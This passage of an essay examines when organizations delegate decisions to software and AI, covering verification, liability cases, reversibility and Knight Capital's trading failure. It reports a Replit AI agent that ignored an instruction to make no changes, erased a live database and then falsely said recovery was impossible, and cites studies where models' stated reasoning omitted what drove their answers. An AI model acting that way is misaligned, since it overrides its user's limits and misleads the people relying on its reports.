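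In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, Ghosh and Reilly (1994) trained a neural network on a card issuer's past transactions, which the issuer had labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. They tested it on all account activity from a later two-month period. The network caught about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rule-based procedures, with about one-twentieth as many false alarms. Mellon Bank began using it on its own cards.

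The fraud-detection software was harder to explain than the rules it outperformed, but the bank could see within weeks which method worked better. Cardholders who notice a purchase they didn't make usually dispute it, and many call the bank when a legitimate purchase fails. Lenders, by contrast, don't find out which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Mortgage underwriting is harder to explain. Freddie Mac kept the full formula behind Loan Prospector to itself, so lenders saw an "accept" or a "caution" but couldn't replay the decision. They mostly needed to know that Freddie Mac would buy the loan, and they could learn that from an "accept". Fast feedback can't be the reason they put up with the secrecy, since mortgages may take years to default. Freddie Mac, however, could test its model immediately on loans it had bought years earlier, whose outcomes it already knew.

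These cases suggest that an organization can delegate a decision with only one of the three checks, as long as that check satisfies whoever could stop the delegation. For card fraud that was the bank, which cared about losses. The customer of the Austrian phone company needed reasons, which a table of default rates would not have given her.

### Which check suits an AI agent?

A company can easily log everything an AI agent does, including every message it sends, every file it opens and every payment it makes. Replaying the choice behind an action is much harder. The language model inside an agent normally picks each word partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The supplier may also have replaced the model since, and the web pages and inboxes the agent read may have changed.

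A company can still check afterwards whether an agent stayed within its limits. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds of less than $25, and a program outside the model enforced the limit. An auditor can check every refund in the log against that limit, as with the tolerance on an invoice, but can't tell from this check whether an $18 refund was deserved.

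Neely argues that an agent's own account of a decision is worth very little in a dispute, because the other side wants to know who authorized the action, within what limits, and what happened. This is an opinion about business practice, but experiments give a further reason to be cautious about such accounts.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones.

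Explanations given afterwards can be wrong too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

People's stated reasons can be unreliable too. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, and 40 percent picked the pair on the far right while 12 percent picked the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. An agent's stated reasons may therefore be no worse than a person's. But a company can give an agent the same choice hundreds of times with one fact changed, which it can't do with an employee. If an agent picks a supplier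 in 70 percent of runs when that supplier is listed first, and in 45 percent when it is listed last, then the order affects the agent's choice, whatever explanation it gives.

American regulators have not settled what records banks should keep. The April guidance on models leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, covers both in a November framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence." The framework includes documentation and auditability among its sixteen components and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the damage an agent could do. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may monitor both average performance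 and rare events that could cause serious harm.

The framework sets no requirements for banks. Canadian banks and insurers, by contrast, had less than a year from July 2026 to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions (Friesen, 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*).

For refunds and other frequent, similar decisions, the best check is probably to combine a log of the limits with a count of the outcomes. A company can have staff re-examine a random sample of refunds and see how many they would have refused. That won't work for a choice the agent makes once, such as which builder to hire for a new warehouse. The company can still check the agent's justification, even if that justification doesn't describe what caused the choice. If the agent says it recommends a builder because its price is 8 percent lower and it can start in March, a manager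 can confirm both facts before signing, but still won't know whether the agent overlooked a better builder.

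## Liability: who pays when the software is wrong

Checking a decision can show that it was wrong, but doesn't settle who pays for the mistake. When an employee makes a mistake at work, the employer is generally responsible. A computer program isn't an employee and can't be sued, so legislatures and courts have had to assign responsibility for its decisions to a person or an organization.

### Whose decision is it?

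In British social security law, officers make benefit decisions on behalf of a minister, the Secretary of State. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* also allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make them. The officer is responsible for the computer but doesn't have to look at the case. A contractor's computer may also make any decision the contractor is allowed to make. Parliament has since extended the section to newer benefits, including Universal Credit, so a computer could lawfully set Danielle Johnson's award each month.

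The section does not define how much supervision makes an officer "responsible". A 2025 article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that fully automated decisions with little human oversight might breach the section. The British benefits department told Parliament that year that its automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. That is less than five minutes saved per claim, so many of the automations probably did small tasks rather than decide whole cases.

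Australian law attributes software's decisions to officials more directly. Under section 6A of the country's social security administration act, added in 2001, the Secretary, who heads the department, may arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the Secretary could make. Each one "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 pieces of federal legislation with provisions of this kind. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) describes a government review that found 46 instances in primary legislation.

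Parliament rarely discussed these provisions. Thirteen of the 35 came in through bills that made many unrelated changes. When one such bill extended the power to child support in 2012, a senator admitted to "a gap in my knowledge" about what it involved and hoped that a minister would explain at a later hearing. Jobberns and Guihot found no record of an explanation.

Only three of the 35 laws limit the power. They cover military veterans, and Parliament debated them in 2017, after the Robodebt controversy. A program may accept a veteran's claim for liability, but only a person may reject one, as with the mortgage program Loan Prospector. A program also may not decide whether the veteran's employment contributed to an injury.

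These clauses protect the agency against the argument that a computer had no power to decide. They can also help the person affected. When Australia included one in its parental leave law, the government explained that treating the computer's decision as the Secretary's would make it open to review.

A tax case shows what can happen without such a clause. A taxpayer, Pintarich, received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt, and he sought a bank loan to pay the rest. The tax office later claimed the interest. Two of three federal judges held that the letter wasn't a "decision", because nobody had reached a conclusion through a mental process, so the office could go back on it. The third judge warned that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

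An appeal does not guarantee a better result. An Australian regulator's program once determined that the business name "Cairnscrete Pumping" was not "nearly identical" to the registered name "Cairns Concrete Pumping". The tribunal member who heard the appeal called the decision "quite absurd" but felt bound by the legislation to uphold it. In another case, a computer canceled a woman's pension because she had not answered its notices, but the tribunal was able to help her because it found special circumstances.

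These clauses establish whose decision it was, but they do not create a right to compensation. Other law determines whether that person or agency must pay for the harm.

### Contracts that no person has read

American contract law had a similar problem with software that buys and sells. Suppose a company's inventory program orders 500 boxes at 2 a.m., and the supplier's program accepts. If a contract required two people to agree, either company could back out by arguing that no person had agreed to the order.

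Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, software can form contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the act, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts version, the Legislature's *Section 14*, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program can also form a contract with a person, for example when a customer clicks to buy.

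The drafters' comments explain that such a program is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A contract requires intention, which comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. The supplier can therefore ship the boxes without checking that somebody meant to order them. This also benefits the buyer, because few suppliers would deal with its program if the buyer could disown the orders.

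The drafters assumed that programs of their time acted only within preset instructions. They expected that some might later act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition. The section doesn't settle what happens if an AI agent orders 5,000 boxes when the company wanted 500. Ordinary contract law, including the law of mistake, still applies, so the result may depend on whether the supplier had reason to notice the error.

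### Air Canada's chatbot

A company may still try to deny responsibility for its software when a customer complains. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

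The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. (The tribunal made two $10 slips in its addition. On its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

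The well-known ruling against Air Canada is narrow. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt won on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defense. The chatbot also only gave advice, and Air Canada's staff decided to refuse the refund.

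A California statute has since ruled out one version of the airline's argument. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, which gives the misdiagnosis of a patient as an example of such harm. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* describes the ban as narrow. A company can still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. For example, a hospital sued over a misdiagnosis could still argue that the software's maker was partly at fault.

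### When the vendor may have to answer

The main question in a lawsuit against Workday is whether a software maker shares the blame. Many American employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

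In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case, arguing that it was a software vendor and not an employer. Judge Rita Lin let the central claims go ahead. The discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

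The judge gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know what it does. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor weren't liable as their agent, nobody would be. The court also refused to treat software differently from a human decision maker, because the distinction could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*).

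The judge also relied on Mobley's allegation that Workday's tools did more than apply the employers' own criteria "in a rote way". A vendor may therefore be more likely to share liability if its software decides which applicants look promising than if it only applies an employer's rule, such as rejecting everyone without a driver's license.

The case could become very large. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that its system had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed, including claims by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening decisions originate from its operations in California,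 according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the court to block a class action and break up the collective of more than 15,000 people claiming age discrimination. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

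Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Even if the two groups of employers were otherwise alike, this comparison would not show whether the features changed who was rejected, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. Testing this would require the applicants' ages and scores, and the data that the two sides exchanged contain no ages.

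Workday's main defense thus depends on who had real authority over each application. If recruiters formed their own view of every applicant, the software only advised them. But if they never looked at applicants with low scores, the software decided those cases, no matter who had the formal right to decide.

### How liability moves the boundary

Liability can make an organization more or less willing to delegate, depending on who bears the loss. The earlier test of when delegation is worthwhile counted only losses the organization bears, and it assumed the organization knew how often the software would be wrong.

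Suppose a clinic is considering diagnostic software, and a wrong diagnosis costs $10,000 on average. The clinic can't tell whether the software is wrong in 1 percent of cases or 5 percent, so its expected loss could be from $100 to $500 per patient. It already pays for insurance that covers its doctors' mistakes. The clinic therefore has a good reason to leave the decision with its doctors, even if the software is more accurate.

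The clinic's problem shrinks if the supplier accepts liability. A supplier that knows its error rate is 1 percent can take on the risk for a little over $100 per patient, while one with an error rate of 5 percent would need to charge more than $500. The clinic can then compare prices without measuring the error rates itself. The supplier's promise has value only if the supplier can pay, so the clinic may also want to see its insurance.

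Software suppliers often limit their liability by contract. Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to check whether a supplier of hiring software will indemnify them (cover their losses) if someone sues.

An organization has the least reason to hesitate before handing a decision to software when the people who lose money from its errors can't easily recover it. This was true of the British benefits department and the Universal Credit fault. If a court had made the department repay every affected claimant, correcting the program early would have been cheaper.

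### Eye screening and prescription renewals

Medicine is a useful test because mistakes can do serious harm and doctors already face lawsuits over them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

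In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software caught about 87 percent of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. If a practice screened 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had more than mild disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and send about 80 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

A family doctor usually can't read a retinal photograph well enough to notice a missed case. If doctors were liable for the device's results, they would be answering for diagnoses they had no way to check. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, therefore accepted liability for the device's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted the same principle as policy, arguing that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage this risk. The doctor remains responsible for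 using the device properly and for acting on the result.

The maker's promise removed one obstacle, but the device didn't become common right away. American doctors had no dedicated billing code for this kind of screening until 2021, and a practice has little reason to buy a camera if nobody will pay for the test.

In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules temporarily for such experiments. The system handles about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It can't renew opioids or drugs for attention disorders, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. A doctor still makes the original choice of drug.

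Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions. Doctors also review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone in that class, and afterward they check only a sample. If all 250 are correct, the true error rate $p$ is probably below the value that solves

$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05$$

which is about 1.2 percent. At any higher rate, a run of 250 correct renewals would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The review should therefore catch a system that is often wrong. But if one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the doctors would have a 78 percent chance of seeing none in the first 250. The insurance matters most for these rare errors, because the initial review is likely to miss them.

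### Insurers divide over AI

An arrangement like Utah's works only if insurers will sell the cover, and some are taking steps to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. In late 2025 several insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked state regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at the time to apply them.

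Insurers are cautious partly because one software fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than about $20 million in a year. If all the companies rely on the same AI model and one fault would lead to a claim from each of them, a bad year costs $1 billion, so the insurer would have to hold far more capital to sell the same cover.

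Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. It pays only if the tool performs worse than was expected when the cover began, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. A wrong answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave would not be enough by itself.

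If exclusions spread, a company's ordinary insurance may cover an employee's mistake but not the same mistake made by AI software. The company would then have a reason to keep a person in charge of the decision even where the software is more accurate. Specialist cover could remove that reason, but insurers have little claims history to price it with.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has made software makers liable for some harms even if they have not accepted liability by contract. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law.

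The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to prove negligence. Moffatt's case, by contrast, depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. A maker can also be liable for a defect introduced after the sale by an update or by the system's continued learning, if these remain under the maker's control.

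Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard, so courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or its causal link to the harm once the injured person shows that it is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A patient who lost her sight because screening software missed her disease could have a claim, but someone wrongly refused a loan, someone paid too small a benefit, or a passenger in Moffatt's position would need another legal basis. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped more of these people prove their cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

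The new rules thus put the most pressure on makers of software that can injure people, such as the software in medical devices. Errors in most of the decisions that organizations delegated first, including those about loans, benefits and prices, cause financial loss. Who pays still depends on national law and the organization's contract with its supplier.

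## Reversibility: whether a wrong decision can be undone

Compensation determines who pays for a mistake, usually long after the harm. It is better to reverse the decision before it does much damage, which is much easier for some decisions than others. A benefits agency that underpays someone by $50 can add $50 to the next payment. But if a hospital's software clears a patient who is going blind, correcting the error later won't restore the sight she has lost.

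### What it takes to undo a decision

An organization can undo a wrong decision only if someone notices the error and someone has the right to correct it. The correction must also be worth the money and effort it takes, and the harm must not have spread too far to repair.

Suppose software refuses a student a grant because a register shows the wrong income for her parents. She will notice the error if the refusal letter gives the figure. The official who takes her call may be able to correct the figure, or may have to wait for the tax office to correct its register. If the correction takes ten minutes, the agency will probably make it, but if she has already missed a term, back payment won't undo that.

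The share of the harm that an organization undoes, which is the $r$ in the earlier cost test, is roughly

$$r = n \times c \times h$$

Here $n$ is the share of errors that someone notices, $c$ is the share of those that the organization corrects, and $h$ is the share of the harm that a correction repairs. If people notice 40 percent of errors, the agency corrects 75 percent of those, and each correction repairs 90 percent of the harm, then $r$ is 0.27. An agency that could refund people in full may still leave most of the harm in place because nobody asks for a refund.

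Errors in a person's favor can be harder to reverse. A family that receives too much has little reason to complain and may have spent the money by the time the agency finds out. Correcting the mistake then leaves the family with a debt.

### Repeated errors

A repeated error is a single software fault that produces the same wrong decision in every case it affects. If a program misreads a field on every form, an agency may have a million decisions to correct. At 20 minutes each, correcting them by hand would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for about 200 people.

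Software can sometimes help undo wrong decisions. If the agency has kept the original data, it can fix the program, run all the cases again and pay everyone the difference. A repeated error may be easier to reverse than a million unrelated mistakes by clerks, which someone would have to find one at a time. But a rerun helps only if the data show which cases were wrong. If the data lack a fact that mattered, staff have to contact people and collect it.

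A repeated error can also do a kind of harm that a single error can't. A landlord may be able to wait for one tenant whose benefit is late, but not for half the building. A company can sell a few unwanted shares at about the market price, but selling billions of dollars' worth will push the price down.

The number of wrong decisions depends on how fast the software works and how long people take to stop it. If it makes $v$ wrong decisions an hour, and people need $t_n$ hours to notice the fault and $t_s$ hours to stop the program, the total is

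$$v\,(t_n + t_s)$$

Staff have weeks to find a fault in a monthly payroll program before it runs again, but they may have almost no time to find one in a program that trades shares.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government uses reversibility to help determine which decisions need human involvement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, sorts automated systems into four levels by the harm their decisions could do.

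| Level | Impact | Typical duration of the harm | Score, as a share of the maximum | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software may |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software may |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person must |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person must |

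The higher levels also need more senior approval. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the secretariat proposed keeping the line between Levels II and III but requiring that people be able to override the software's decisions at every level. It also asked departments to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and to use these records to find faults. The records would help with repeated errors, because a dozen similar complaints may point to one cause.

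The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the tax agency. The directive covers software that only advises an official, but not programs that just carry out a calculation or apply a clear legal rule. It might therefore not cover a calculation like the one behind the Universal Credit fault.

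### How the questionnaire assigns a level

A department finds its system's level by filling in a questionnaire. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If $R$ is the number of risk points and $M$ the number of points for precautions, the final score is

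$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 61.6 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \ge 61.6 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 61.6 is 80 percent of the available points for precautions. The department then divides $S$ by 169 to find the level.

For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent, which is Level III, so a person has to make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 points for precautions, the score falls to 48 percent and the software may decide alone. Some of those precautions, such as an audit trail or an appeals process, make errors easier to find and correct. Others, such as consulting interested groups, may improve the system without making its decisions easier to reverse.

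Reversibility is prominent in the definitions of the levels but counts for much less in the score. The questions about a decision's impact, including reversibility, are worth a total of 52 points, while the questions about data are worth 55. A system that received every impact point and no others would score 31 percent, or Level II. In practice, such a system would probably receive points elsewhere, but nothing in the scoring automatically sends an irreversible decision to a person.

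The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A department that doesn't know whether it could undo a decision therefore gets the same score on that question as one that knows it could.

### An assessment of unemployment benefits

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for unemployment benefits, had a backlog of old claims to recalculate. New information about a person's earlier job can change the benefit rate, but usually doesn't. The department trained a program to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the files in the last group without an official recalculating them.

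The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the program 27 points, which at the time meant Level II.

| What the questions covered | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits | Yes | 3 |
| Type of decision | Social assistance | 1 |
| Replaces a decision by a person | Yes | 3 |
| Reversibility | Reversible | 1 |
| Duration of the impact | Brief | 1 |
| Rights, health, finances and environment | Little or no impact on any | 4 |
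| Source and sensitivity of the data | Mainly personal data from several sources | 14 |

The department explained that the claims were no longer active and that the sums were small. People who should have received a higher benefit would lose an estimated median of C$300 and an average of C$900.

The assessment estimated that about 10 percent of recalculations would change the benefit, and that the program identified unchanged claims with 90 percent accuracy. If this means that 90 percent of the files the program closed needed no change, the department could have done equally well by closing files at random. The assessment does not define the accuracy figure, so it may mean something else.

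Small losses can also add up. If the program closed 100,000 files in a year and 3 percent of them should have led to a higher benefit, 3,000 people would lose a total of C$2.7 million at the average figure. On the questionnaire, the effect on each person would still count as "little to no impact".

A later assessment by Employment and Social Development Canada covers a closely related program with a workload of about 300,000 recalculations a year. It scored 30 points but was rated Level I. The questionnaire had changed in the meantime. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has adjusted the scoring as it added questions, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. An earlier version of the secretariat's tool has a maximum of 126 points, so 30 points would be about 24 percent of the maximum.

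Some of the answers had changed too. According to the first assessment, the program worked in an area of intense public scrutiny, but according to the second, it didn't. The program's classification also changed from replacing a human decision to partial automation, although the description of its task was worded the same in both.

At the lower level, the department no longer had to tell claimants that it was using the software. It could fairly call the decision reversible because officials would recalculate a claim if the person asked, but people who don't know that a program has closed their file have little reason to ask. The department's random spot checks could find some wrongly closed files, and the 2024 proposal would require public notice at every level.

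### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading does not fit easily with the idea that organizations delegate decisions they can undo. A bad trade is hard to reverse because losses build up in seconds and the buyer may already have resold the shares. Firms gave trading to software anyway, partly because people are too slow to compete and because a single bad trade usually costs the firm little.

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in American listed stocks when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

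Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

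In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail investor program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the installation.

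At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff about the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so the server kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

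Senior staff soon saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block orders. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading.

They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault. More orders now set off Power Peg, and the losses grew faster.

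In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed Knight's $2 million limit in less than a second.

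### What markets use instead of reversal

Brokers can block a bad order before it reaches the exchange instead of undoing the trade later. An SEC rule from 2010 requires them to stop orders that would exceed a preset limit on the firm's capital, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. Knight had such checks in other systems but not enough in the router. One control kept prices within 9.5 percent of the best quote, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

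Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted positions. At that rate, an automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have kept the loss to about $7 million. The trades would still have been irreversible, but the firm could have absorbed the loss.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

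Markets can also stop trading to give people time to think. For most of the trading day, American exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock if its price moves too far too fast. An error like Knight's, which pushed some stocks up and others down, would probably not trigger a market-wide halt. Halts also don't reverse trades that have already gone through.

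Exchanges can cancel some of those trades, but only if the price was clearly wrong. Under the rules in force in 2012, if an error affected one stock priced above $50, exchanges could cancel trades made at least 3 percent away from a reference price. If an error affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30 percent. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, and the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six. The rules made trades hardest to cancel when an error affected many stocks, which is the kind of error software is most likely to make.

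Canceling all of Knight's trades would have moved part of the loss from Knight to people who had done nothing wrong. The trades had changed the prices that other investors paid and received, and many of those investors would have made further trades in response. Canceling them would also have given trading firms less reason to pay for controls. But even under a strict rule against canceling trades, a firm that fails because of one missed server may leave its customers and lenders with losses.

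### Making decisions easier to undo

A decision's reversibility depends partly on the precautions around it, and organizations can add some themselves.

A delay gives people time to find an error before it has any effect. Suppose a company's software approves 2,000 payments a day, a fault begins on Monday morning, and someone discovers it on Thursday morning. Without a delay, 6,000 wrong payments have gone out. If the company holds every payment for two days, only Monday's 2,000 have gone out, and it can cancel the rest. But every supplier also waits two days longer for correct payments. For a suspicious card purchase or a stock trade, even a short delay may defeat the purpose of the decision.

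A cap limits the harm from wrong decisions but doesn't undo it. It has to apply to the total as well as to each decision. An AI agent limited to $25 per refund can still pay out $200,000 by making 10,000 wrong refunds of $20. Knight's router similarly needed a limit on its combined orders, because checking each order separately could miss the problem.

A trial run can expose a fault while it affects only a few cases, but only if the trial includes the conditions that cause the fault. In Utah, doctors review a trial set of prescriptions before the software may act alone. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the exchange's program had not started yet, so the first days could hardly have shown what would happen when real orders carried the reused flag.

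Backups let an organization restore lost records, except for changes made since the last copy. They can't recall an e-mail, reverse a payment or take back a secret that someone has already read. They fail if the software that destroys the records can also destroy the backups.

### An AI agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent nevertheless ran commands that erased the production database, the live copy the application depended on. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

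The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the database with Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state.

Lemkin could reverse the deletion because he noticed it quickly, had the right to restore the data and could do so easily, and because the loss had not yet caused much harm elsewhere. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or given it up. People therefore need a way to find out what they can undo without relying on the agent's account.

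Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent can then make mistakes on a test copy without affecting the live data. This separation is a stronger precaution than Lemkin's instruction, which the agent was able to ignore, but it works only as long as the agent has no access to the live database. A company may have to grant that access if it wants the agent to update customers' records.

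## Human sign-off and who really decides

Lemkin had told the Replit agent to change nothing without his permission, but nothing made it wait for his answer. With human sign-off, a decision has no effect until a person approves it. European legislators have relied on sign-off for almost fifty years to keep software from making certain decisions alone. Whether it works depends on what the person does before signing.

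### From France's 1978 data law to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link the files that different agencies held on each citizen. The outcry led to the data-protection law of January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involved judging a person's behavior. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all. An agency or a company could use a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision.

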